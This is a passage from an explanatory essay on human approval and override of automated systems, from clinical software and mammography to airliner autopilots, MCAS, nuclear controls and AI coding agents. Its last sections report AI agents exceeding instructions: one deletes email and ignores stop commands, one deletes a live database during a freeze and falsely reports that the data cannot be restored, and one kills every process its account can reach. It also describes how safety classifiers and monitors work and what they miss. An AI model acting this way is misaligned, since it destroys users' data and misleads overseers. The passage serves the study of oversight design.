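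Time is the easiest of these to take away. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues asked experts in psychology and computer science to check how an AI system had graded student tests. The experts had a sample solution and 20 minutes to check 82 graded answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the kinds of mistake the AI tended to make, or concentrating on borderline grades. Faas and colleagues were collecting ideas for interface design, so it is unclear which approach would have caught the most errors. But when an employer sets such a pace, or lets doctors sign off insurance refusals in bulk, approval is mostly a formality.

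### The FDA's test of independent review

US law attaches a real consequence to whether a clinician can check a machine's advice. In 2016 Congress removed some clinical decision support software, which gives health professionals recommendations about patients, from the legal definition of a medical device. A company can sell such software without FDA clearance if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not process medical images or continuous signals, such as a heart trace.
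2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single laboratory result.
3. It supports the professional's judgement and does not replace it.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's non-binding guidance on these criteria, revised in January 2026, is unusually specific about what independent review requires. It recommends that developers identify the input data, explain in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, and describe the patients whose data they used, so that clinicians can judge whether their own patients are similar. It also recommends that the output show what is unknown about the patient, including missing or corrupted data. The pharmacist would probably find a notice that the allergy record is unavailable more useful than all the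 accuracy statistics.

The pharmacist's software is close to one of the FDA's examples, a program that recommends one antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Before the revision, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy, unregulated software could provide only a list of treatments. The FDA now says it will not enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This is sensible, because adding inappropriate options to a list doesn't help anyone. But a clinician who no longer has to choose from a list can accept the recommendation without thinking, so the fourth criterion matters more now.

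Software for urgent decisions fails that criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. The FDA is lenient towards a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems, but regulates the program as a device if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. The agency makes a similar distinction between chronic back pain and acute back pain after an injury. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has moved this limit from the third criterion to the fourth without settling when a decision counts as time-critical. Choosing an antibiotic for septic shock presumably counts, but it is less clear whether choosing one that the patient needs by this evening does.

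The FDA treats urgency separately because, it says, automation bias grows when people have no time to consider other information. It cites only a 2004 conference paper, which is weak evidence for a rule that determines whether a product needs clearance. A simpler reason, which needs no citation, is that people can't review evidence they have no time to read.

The fourth criterion concerns what the software enables, so a pharmacist with every record on her screen counts as able to review them even if she reads none. The FDA suggests usability testing only "in some cases". The guidance also doesn't address the burden of refusing a recommendation, which the hospital controls. Software that advises patients rather than professionals remains a device in any case, as does software that analyses continuous glucose readings. A manufacturer therefore can't take an insulin pump out of FDA regulation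 by having the wearer approve each dose.

### A thousand decisions a day

Even a reviewer with good evidence and enough time makes mistakes. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a day and 1% of them are wrong. Suppose also that the reviewer catches 60% of the wrong decisions and stops 5% of the right ones.

The reviewer catches six of the ten errors and misses four. She also stops 5% of the 990 correct decisions, or 49.5 on an average day, so about 89% of her 55.5 stops are mistaken. If each review takes three minutes, reviewing all 1,000 decisions takes 50 hours, which is more than six people can do in eight-hour shifts.

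In general, if *p* is the share of decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong decisions she catches and *f* the share of right decisions she stops, the mistaken share of her stops is (1 − *p*)*f* / [(1 − *p*)*f* + *pc*]. When *p* is small, the correct decisions swamp everything else, and improving the machine makes the reviewer look worse:

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Errors caught per day | Errors passed per day | Right decisions stopped per day | Stops that are mistaken | Review hours per error caught |
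|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 40 | 45 | 43% | 0.8 |
| 1% | 6 | 4 | 49.5 | 89% | 8.3 |
| 0.1% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 50 | 99% | 83 |
| 0.01% | 0.06 | 0.04 | 50 | 99.9% | 833 |

In the bottom row, the reviewers catch one error about every 17 days and stop more than 800 correct decisions in that time. The table's fixed catch rate of 60% is also likely too high for them, because reviewers whose last 800 objections were all mistaken have good reason to object less.

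Whether review is worthwhile depends on what happens after a reviewer stops a decision. If a colleague just takes a five-minute second look, 50 mistaken stops take up about four hours. If a patient goes without the right antibiotic, the review has replaced ten wrong decisions with four wrong approvals and about 50 wrong refusals. Ignoring salaries, review at a 1% error rate does more good than harm only if a missed error is more than about eight times as harmful as a mistaken stop. At a 0.1% error rate, it has to be more than 83 times as harmful. Approval therefore suits decisions where an error would be grave and a delay would do little harm, such as releasing a large payment or deleting a database.

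The reviewer needs far fewer hours if she sees only the decisions most likely to be wrong. Suppose a screening program picks out 100 of the 1,000 decisions, and these contain seven of the ten errors. With the same accuracy as before, she catches 4.2 errors, wrongly stops 4.7 correct decisions and finishes in five hours. She catches 70% as many errors as she would by reviewing all 1,000 decisions, in a tenth of the time. But the other three errors a day never reach a human, so whoever sets the screening rule has taken over part of the reviewer's authority.

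### Reading scans with AI advice

The calculation above also ignores the machine's effect on the reviewer's catch rate. In experiments, the machine's answer changes what people see, and therefore how many errors they catch.

The knee experiment by Wang and colleagues shows both sides of this. In a randomised crossover, the same clinicians worked with and without AI, in random order. With AI, their average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, so errors fell from about 26 to about seven over the study's 200 knees. By the figure Bauer cites, automation bias accounted for a little under half of those seven, or roughly three. The advice thus removed far more errors than it introduced. This doesn't show that the clinicians were good at checking the AI, since they may mostly have been agreeing with a system that was usually right.

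Wang and colleagues also proposed hiding the AI's diagnosis when its output falls in a range they found more likely to mislead clinicians. They estimated that this would reduce automation bias by 41.7%, but the estimate comes from the same data, and a hospital would want to see it tested on new readers.

The mammogram experiment described earlier, by Dratsch and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023), tested on its own how well radiologists check a suggestion. The radiologists assigned each mammogram to a standard category of suspicion after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it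 was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, 25% among moderately experienced ones and 46% among very experienced ones.

Even the best group therefore did worse than the 60% in the worked example, although they did this task for a living. The very experienced group had only five people, and no real patient depended on their answers, so the exact numbers deserve some caution. But 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong, a much higher rate than a hospital would tolerate from a product, and readers who see fewer errors may be even less suspicious.

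Part of the problem may be that people see the machine's decision before forming their own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this effect as anchoring, which makes people agree with an AI system more readily. A hospital could require radiologists to record a judgement before seeing the machine's. Their judgement would then be more independent, but they would have to do the whole reading themselves, and hospitals often buy the software to save that time.

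Sweden's MASAI trial tested AI in a different role, deciding how many radiologists should read each mammogram. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish screening. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or an AI-supported procedure, in which software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read mammograms scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring images.

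Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that the AI-supported procedure needed 44% fewer readings than standard double reading and found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0. Some of the additional cancers may have been harmless, so a more informative measure is the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds and which screening may have missed. Gommers and colleagues reported in 2026 that this rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with standard double reading. The difference was small enough that the trial could establish only that the AI procedure was no worse.

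This is good evidence that a second human reading adds little when software has already rated the scan as low-risk. It is weaker evidence for removing the first reading, since a radiologist still read every mammogram in the trial. The software both sorted the scans and marked them, so the trial doesn't show how much of the extra detection came from each.

### Two people for one face

EU lawmakers were writing a requirement for a second human check into the AI Act while Sweden was finding a way to use fewer second readers in screening. Article 14(5) covers remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. The deployer may not act or make a decision based on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. One refusal is therefore enough to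 block action on the match.

If a stadium uses such a system, where national law permits it, the software may wrongly match a man in the queue to a banned fan. That mistake humiliates him publicly, while a two-minute delay does the stadium very little harm, so the arithmetic above favors approval. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm a claimed identity, such as passport gates.

Article 14(5) requires the two people to verify the identification separately, but it does not expressly require the deployer to hide the first person's answer from the second. If the second guard can see that her colleague has already pressed "confirmed", she can defer to his judgment as well as to the machine's result. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, says that the system's operator may be one of the two people and that automatic records of their separate verifications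 could be sufficient. The guards may also be looking at the same blurred photograph, and the second check adds less if they tend to make the same mistakes.

The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match can do some of the most damage in these settings, since a wrongly identified person may lose their liberty. Police sometimes have to act within seconds, which would be a reasonable argument for an exception in urgent cases, but this exception is broader.

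### Permission prompts in coding agents

Coding agents are AI systems that write software by running commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked the user for approval before running a command or changing a file, so a developer might answer dozens or hundreds of requests a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of them, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

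A high approval rate proves little by itself, because approving 97% of commands could be exactly right if 97% of them are harmless. Users' settings are better evidence. About half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that approved some commands in advance, often one broad enough to let almost anything run, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks bypassed. Users who avoided the checks in these ways probably didn't think the checks were protecting them.

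Anthropic then directly measured how often people catch dangerous commands. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work in a test environment, without telling them which behaviour it was studying. Partway through each session, one permission request contained a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while an automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. In 800 cases the classifier blocked a command that the human had approved, and in six cases the human refused a command that the classifier had allowed. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

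At a catch rate of 13.6%, a reviewer would stop between one and two of the ten daily errors in the worked example. Developers may do somewhat better in real life, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed something. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because agents that stop less often get more work done. But a lack of personal stake alone does not easily explain the decline over a session, which fits what Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue.

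In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several of its plans. A classifier checks the riskier actions, such as commands and web requests, and blocks those it judges dangerous. The agent then usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the human takes over approvals again. The default for most actions has therefore changed from consent, where an action waits for human approval, to exception, where it proceeds unless stopped. Anthropic says it made the change because people click through approval requests, the classifier is safer than a typical user, and uninterrupted agents can work for longer. Teams and companies that adopted the mode submitted about 25% more code changes for review.

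To keep the classifier's evidence independent, Anthropic shows it the user's messages and the commands but removes the agent's own explanations, which could persuade it to approve a bad action. Anthropic also withholds the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might have planted instructions. The drawback is that the classifier loses useful context. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier has no way to check whether the agent looked that ID up or made it up.

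In an earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised. For example, when a user asked the agent to tidy up a code change, the classifier treated the request as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. At these rates, the classifier would catch about eight errors and stop four correct decisions each day in the worked example, without the 50 hours. The comparison is rough because the rates come from separate samples that are rather small or company-specific, but the human figures would have to be very wrong to reverse the result.

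Anthropic's evidence from real use is less convincing. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes, and cautious people may choose manual approval for their most dangerous work.

Mitchell and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from approval fatigue. They want developers to support the human approver with well-timed interruptions and displays that make the agent's actions easier to understand. Anthropic compared its classifier with ordinary permission requests, so its results don't settle whether better-designed requests would work. But Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks, which suggests that better requests might work. Many of those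 rejections are surely matters of taste, but they show that people do read and refuse requests about things they understand and care about.

The two approaches can be combined. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer named Kai who uses auto mode for all the code he writes but goes back to approving actions by hand when the agent reviews a colleague's work. Anthropic warns against treating the classifier as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. It seems right for software to screen the hundreds of routine commands and for a person to approve the few that could do lasting damage.

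### Release gates at OpenAI

AI companies also require approval for much larger decisions, such as whether to release a new model. On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news account of the document.

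OpenAI's check between research and staff use of a model may matter more than its low profile suggests. During research, the model works in a sandbox, an enclosed environment without internet access. Once staff can use it for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure. Before giving staff access, 日本時事新聞 reports, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions and replays records of past coding work to see how it behaves. Before public release, the company runs more tests, re-examines the warnings its monitors raised during staff use, and has outside parties test the most capable models.

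These reviewers are better placed than someone answering permission requests because they make few decisions and have test results and monitoring records to read. But most of their evidence comes from their own company, and the outside testing comes at the last gate, after the model has had access to internal systems.

A release gate is weakest when someone has to refuse. The pharmacist who refuses only has to make a phone call, but a company that refuses to release a finished model can lose a great deal of money and its place ahead of competitors. So it matters who has the right to approve. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group with expertise but no veto recommended safeguards, the company's leadership approved or rejected the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversaw those decisions. In the November 2026 account, the advisory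 group checks decisions at some points, and the Safety and Security Committee, which now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, oversees them.

That committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). The group quotes court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that it had "sort of formally requested a delay of models" on two occasions. Kolter described these as requests, though a request from a committee that can block a release may be enough to delay it. Smith (2026) reports in *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* that OpenAI also scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 over safety concerns. So the company does sometimes refuse to release a model, even when refusing is expensive. These cases don't show how often it should have refused but didn't.

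In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that same month, OpenAI proposes moving approval earlier still, to the training stage. It argues that continuing any reinforcement learning run of a frontier model, in which the model learns from rewards for its attempts, should require structured safety documentation. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that aviation and nuclear regulators expect. Training would then have a consent default, stopping unless someone made the case for continuing. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and concedes that matching the rigour of those industries will be hard, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody has analysed.

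Approval at a gate also covers only the conditions under which a model will work. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work together on one hard mathematical problem, and it cites the volume of actions that no person reviews individually as one reason for strict controls on research. If each agent requested one approval an hour and each approval took three minutes, OpenAI would need 500 reviewers working at once. After such a run begins, people can control it mainly by noticing a problem and stopping the run.

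## Override while the machine is acting

Someone who can refuse permission beforehand may have time to think, but someone who overrides a machine has to think while it keeps working. A successful override needs four things:

- Notice: the person detects that something is wrong.
- Understanding: the person works out what the machine is doing, at least well enough to choose the right response.
- Control: a switch or command is within reach, and the fault has not disabled it.
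- Safe state: the person can bring the system to a condition in which it does no further harm.

All of this has to happen before the damage is done. The insulin pump described earlier injects six units over four minutes, or 1.5 units a minute. Suppose the wearer takes 60 seconds to wake up, 45 seconds to realise that the glucose reading makes no sense and 15 seconds to find the stop button. By then she has received three units. Finding the button accounts for only an eighth of the delay, though people tend to think of it first. A louder alarm that woke her 40 seconds sooner would spare her a whole unit, compared with a quarter of a unit for a better-placed button that saved ten seconds.

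### Manual controls in a nuclear plant

A reactor's protection system prevents or limits accidents through protective actions, such as shutting the reactor down or starting emergency cooling. The most important override in a control room is starting a protective action that the system should have started but didn't. For example, if the system fails to shut the reactor down, its inaction is in effect a decision to leave the reactor running, and the operator overrides that decision by shutting it down.

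The basic design for this is more than fifty years old. In the original Regulatory Guide 1.62, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC, 1973), the NRC's predecessor, recommended that operators be able to start every protective action "at the system level" from switches within easy reach in the control room. One switch should do everything the automatic system would do, including starting the supporting equipment and moving valves in the right order. The AEC rejected the argument that separate switches for each component would be enough, because an operator working through them may leave out the supporting steps.

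The guide also limits how much equipment the manual and automatic paths share. Ideally they share only the last devices in the chain and the machinery those devices move. In a pressurised water reactor, for example, magnets hold the control rods above the core, and opening a set of breakers cuts the magnets' power so that the rods drop. Either a computer or a switch that bypasses it can open the breakers.

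In 1973 engineers mostly worried about a single part failing, which they could protect against with backup parts. Software weakens this protection, because four copies of a program all contain the same bug. A common-cause failure is a fault that disables both a system and its backup. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides staff who review digital safety systems, explains that engineers cannot fully test such systems unless the design is relatively simple. A bug may therefore stay hidden until an unusual event triggers it in every copy at once.

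The NRC's policy on these failures has four points. The first three require the company to look for shared faults, analyse their effects, and show that it can prevent or limit them or that they add little risk. The fourth requires displays and controls in the main control room that are "independent and diverse" from the digital system, meaning that a fault in that system is unlikely to disable them too. Operators must be able to use them to start the plant's critical safety functions at the system level. In today's reactors, these functions are controlling the chain reaction, removing heat from the core, keeping enough coolant in the reactor, sealing the containment building and keeping it intact.

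The displays matter as much as the controls. If the only pressure reading comes from the computer that has failed, an operator with a working switch has no reason to use it. The fourth point therefore covers notice and understanding as well as control. It also covers the safe state, and lists heat removal beside shutdown because a reactor that has just shut down still produces roughly 6 to 7% of its full heat from radioactive decay.

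If a company relies on a manual action to deal with a software fault, NRC reviewers consider where the control connects, which should be downstream of any equipment the fault could affect. A "shut down" button on a touchscreen may only send a request to the protection computer, so it does nothing if that computer has frozen. Many consumer devices have stop buttons of this kind, including any insulin pump that its wearer can stop only through the malfunctioning software.

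The NRC does not require the independent controls to be hardwired or to meet the strictest quality grade, unless another rule requires it. Under the policy the commissioners approved in 2023, a company may also propose a different approach to the fourth point if the plant's design has "a commensurate level of safety". The argument for a different approach, like the one for lighter operator licences at self-reliant plants, covers only the faults that designers thought of, whereas a separate switch may also help with a fault nobody foresaw.

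### The autopilot disconnect

The US design rule for airliner autopilots, the eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, requires a quick-disconnect for the autopilot on each control wheel and one for the automatic throttle on the thrust levers. Either pilot can therefore disconnect without reaching across the cockpit or asking the other. The manufacturer must also analyse what happens if the disconnect itself fails, and the FAA's guidance on the rule, *AC 25.1329-1C*, includes a section on alternative ways to disengage the autopilot.

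A startled pilot may just push or pull the controls instead of looking for the button. The rule also forbids the autopilot from creating a potential hazard when a pilot applies force against it. Such a hazard arose at Nagoya in 1994, when the pilots of a China Airlines Airbus A300 tried to push the nose down while the autopilot was in a mode for climbing away from the runway. The autopilot moved the tail's stabiliser the other way, and the aircraft eventually pitched up steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

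Section 25.1329 also requires the cockpit to show which mode the autopilot is in. The position of a selector switch doesn't count as an indication, presumably because the system can change modes without the switch moving. When the autopilot disengages, both pilots must get a visual and audible warning that is distinct from every other warning. Otherwise each might assume that the other, or the autopilot, is flying.

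The safe state is a pilot flying the aircraft by hand. The rule limits how much disengagement may disturb the flight path, so that the pilot can manage the transition. The disturbance must be minor in normal conditions, and even in rare conditions recovery must not require exceptional skill, alertness or strength. This override is unusually complete, but it depends on a trained person at the controls. It also depends on timing, since the rule assumes that the pilot starts to correct the flight path "within a reasonable period of time" after a malfunction.

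### MCAS and the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moved the horizontal stabiliser. This is the small wing at the tail whose angle, or trim, determines whether the aircraft holds its attitude without the pilot pushing or pulling on the controls. MCAS worked only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were up, so pilots could not stop it with the autopilot's quick-disconnect button.

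The original version worked like this:

1. A sensor measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. MCAS used one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.
2. If the reading was above a threshold, MCAS trimmed the nose down, for up to about ten seconds.
3. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with electric trim switches on their control wheels.
4. If the reading was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS trimmed the nose down again.

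When a sensor was faulty, pilots who overrode MCAS with the trim switch stopped it for only five seconds. To stop it for good, they had to use two cutout switches on the control stand. These disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor, so the pilots then had to trim by turning a wheel by hand.

Pulling back on the control column cut off automatic nose-down trim on earlier 737s, but it didn't stop MCAS. Boeing bypassed the cutoff for MCAS because a pilot close to a stall might be pulling back just when the software was supposed to work. The change made sense for that situation, but it disabled the most instinctive way to override the software.

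Boeing's safety analysis still relied on pilots. The NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, reported in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing assumed pilots would readily recognise an unwanted trim movement from the turning trim wheel, the change in flight path or the force on the column. They would then pull back on the column and promptly re-trim to remove the force. If the movement continued, they would recognise a "runaway stabilizer" and carry out its procedure from memory, including using the cutout switches. Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed the crew would respond within three seconds.

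Boeing's simulator tests moved the stabiliser without simulating the failed sensor behind the movement, so the test pilots faced none of the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off. The simulated movement was at most 0.6 degrees, while the final version of MCAS could move the stabiliser 2.5 degrees at low speed. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they expected the crew to trim out each one.

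On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air crew flew a 737 MAX from Denpasar to Jakarta with a left sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, went off at takeoff and continued for the whole flight. Airspeed and altitude alerts also appeared. When the aircraft kept pitching down, a third pilot travelling in the cockpit warned that it was diving. The captain used the cutout switches, and the crew landed safely. They had taken three minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem. In his maintenance report the captain left out both the stick shaker and the runaway trim.

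The next morning the same aircraft took off with a different crew as Lion Air flight 610. The stick shaker went off again, the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes, and MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds once the flaps were up. The captain pulled back on the control column in less than two seconds, but he used the trim switches only after MCAS had stopped trimming. The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which disabled MCAS, and retracted them. Over the next six minutes MCAS activated more than 20 times.

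The captain countered MCAS each time it activated, while the first officer struggled to find and complete the checklist for unreliable airspeed. Near the end, the captain handed over the controls without mentioning that he had been trimming continually. The first officer trimmed too little, and the pull needed on the column rose to 103 pounds (about 46 kg). The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing's flight manuals and training had not mentioned MCAS.

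The three-second assumption was partly right. The captain of flight 610 reacted in time, as the crew of the previous flight had, but he was responding to force on the column and had not diagnosed the fault. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts affect pilots. Trim that stops and starts also looks little like the continuous runaway described in the procedure, and the loudest warnings pointed to a different checklist.

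Nine days after the accident, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual to describe the effects of a faulty sensor and instruct crews to set the switches to cutout and leave them there. The pilots of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 therefore had information that the Lion Air pilots did not. On 10 March 2019, shortly after takeoff, their left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one. MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain only partly reversed it. After a second activation, the crew discussed the cutout switches and evidently used them.

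The crew had noticed the fault, found the right response and stopped the software, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down. The cutout switches had also disconnected the electric trim, the quickest way to correct this. The first officer tried the hand wheel and told the captain that it was not working. Thrust was still at its takeoff setting, and air loads on the stabiliser grow with speed. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder recorded two brief electric trim inputs, consistent with the crew having switched the motor back on. Five seconds later MCAS activated again. The crew could not counter it with either the column or the electric trim, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. All 157 people on board died.

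Boeing's analysis assumed that ordinary crews would respond correctly within seconds. Three crews in a row did not respond as it assumed, including the Denpasar crew, who landed safely. Some pilots have argued that a better crew would have saved either of the aircraft that crashed, by reducing thrust sooner or using the cutout switches at once, and the Denpasar flight shows that recovery was possible. The NTSB left the pilots' actions to the investigations in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Even an excellent response on flight 302 would not have made the cutout switches a complete override, because somebody still had to undo the trim.

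Most of the changes to MCAS made an override less necessary. An FAA official told a congressional hearing in 2019 that the revised MCAS would compare both sensors, stay off if they differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and activate only once unless the problem had been "completely resolved" (Air101, 2019). The sensors differed by about 20 and 59 degrees on the two fatal flights, so the revised MCAS would have stayed off on both. When the FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, it also required that pilots be able to counter MCAS with the column alone, that a working alert warn them when the sensors disagreed, and that they train in a simulator.

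The NTSB recommended that manufacturers of other airliners check their assumptions about pilots against every alert that a failure could cause, and that the FAA develop standards for displays that show pilots which action to take first. When a crew faces several alarms at once, such a display might help them more than another switch would.

### When stopping the treatment is dangerous

Pilots can usually take over an airliner by hand, but switching off a medical device is unsafe for some patients. A person with type 1 diabetes whose insulin pump stops can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, within hours. Intensive care patients in shock may depend on a constant infusion of noradrenaline to keep their blood pressure up. The drug wears off so quickly that their blood pressure can collapse within minutes if the pump stops, and patients who depend on a ventilator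 have even less time if it fails.

The international standard IEC 60601-1-10 covers physiologic closed-loop controllers, devices that measure something in the patient's body and adjust the treatment to keep that measurement near a target. The standard treats fallback mode, the state a device enters when it can no longer control the treatment reliably, as part of the design. A device can enter fallback by itself, and a nurse who switches off automatic control needs the device to enter a state that is just as safe for the patient.

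Choosing that state can be difficult. Suppose a controller keeps a patient's blood pressure steady with five micrograms of noradrenaline a minute. A porter lowers the bed by 20 centimetres but leaves the pressure sensor on its pole. The sensor is now too high relative to the patient and reads about 15 mmHg too low, so the controller raises the dose to nine micrograms a minute. Then the sensor cable comes loose, and the controller detects the loss of signal.

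The patient's blood pressure may collapse if the pump stops, but holding the last dose would keep giving nearly twice what the patient needed. A better choice might be the average dose from the hour before the readings changed, with an alarm that brings a nurse quickly. That dose is safe only for a while, because the pump no longer responds if the patient bleeds or recovers. The designer therefore has to decide both what the fallback delivers and how long it can last.

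The Omnipod 5's fallback to a background rate works on a similar principle. It keeps the pump from automatically delivering a large overdose when data is missing, while usually keeping some insulin flowing. But a background rate doesn't cover a large meal, so the wearer still has to notice the alert, understand that the pump is no longer adapting and take over.

A nurse who takes over needs to know that automatic control has ended, what the device is delivering now and what it was delivering before the fault. If the display shows only "sensor error", she has a reason to act but not enough information to choose a dose. Manual mode has to work without the failed sensor, and preferably without the software that misread it. A stop button would be the wrong control for many of these patients, even though it would pass an inspection that checks only whether the device has an override.

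### Stopping an AI agent

The list of abilities in Article 14(4) of the EU AI Act, which ends with a stop button or similar means of halting the system safely, covers all four needs on paper, which many company policies do not. But the article sets no time limit and does not define a safe state. It also does not expressly require the stop control to be independent of the software it stops, which the NRC's fourth point does require.

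(American legislators have shown interest in the button too. In August 2026 they were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to a news article on the website of a congressman, Rep. Ted Lieu's office's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).)

An incident in February 2026 shows why an override should be independent of the system it stops. Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, had connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on a computer at her home. By her account, she told it to suggest messages to delete and wait for her approval. Her inbox was so large that the agent condensed the earlier conversation to save space, lost her instruction, and began deleting messages. She saw this on her phone and repeatedly told it to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer and ended the program.

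Yue noticed the problem immediately, understood it and had a safe state available, since stopping the agent would not harm her inbox. Only the control failed, because her messages from the phone went to the agent as more text to process and so depended on the same software that had already lost one of her instructions. Ending the program on the computer did not depend on the agent responding. In the NRC's terms, that control was downstream of the fault. If the phone app had included a separate command to end the program, she would not have had to run to the computer.

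In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted the application's live database even though he had declared a freeze on changes, and he found out afterwards. A stop button would hardly have helped, because a fast command can finish before anyone reads it. Being able to undo the deletion did help. The agent had told Lemkin that restoring the data was impossible, but it worked when he tried it. Replit then moved to separate its customers' test databases from their live ones, which protects the live data even when nobody is watching the agent.

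AI companies need to be able to stop many agents at once. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks jobs running models on the company's research infrastructure and can halt the models' output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI built it to keep working when other systems fail. If Control Room goes down, model output stops, much as control rods drop when their magnets lose power. Stopping by default is sensible for research, where an unnecessary halt wastes money and time, but it would be a poor default for the noradrenaline pump.

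Whether 35 seconds is fast depends on the work. If 10,000 agents each act every five seconds, they take 70,000 actions between the decision to stop them and the halt. The 35 seconds start only when a person decides to intervene or an automatic rule triggers the halt. If a monitor takes ten minutes to raise an alert and a person takes five more to judge it, cutting the halt from 35 seconds to five would shorten the total by about 3%.

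OpenAI has therefore automated some of the decisions. If its monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, 日本時事新聞 reports. Under the company's September 2026 guidelines for training, a run also pauses if nobody acknowledges a priority alert by its deadline, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report. The run therefore doesn't continue just because an engineer is asleep or overworked. But someone with 40 alerts on the screen can acknowledge all of them in a minute without understanding them.

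None of this helps if the monitors raise no alert. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed during limited internal use in new ways that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, then added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more visibility and control before restoring limited access. To check the new monitoring, OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

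In one of the missed cases, several searches had frozen, and the model ran a command that forcibly ends every process its account is permitted to end. That may do little harm in a disposable test environment, but on a shared machine, under an account with wider permissions, it could end a colleague's week-long calculation or the program that records what the agent does. The command takes effect almost at once, so a person watching the screen would have no time to override it. Limiting in advance which processes the agent's account can end would be more useful.

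Halting a model's output also does not undo its earlier actions. A program that the agent started may keep running. If the agent was moving a company's customer records from one database to another, stopping it halfway may leave some records in both and others in neither. Database engineers have long prevented this with transactions, which group changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. An agent that works inside transactions has a safe state to return to at every step, but emails, payments to strangers and the movements of a machine already in motion cannot be grouped this way.

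## When the automatic system outranks the human

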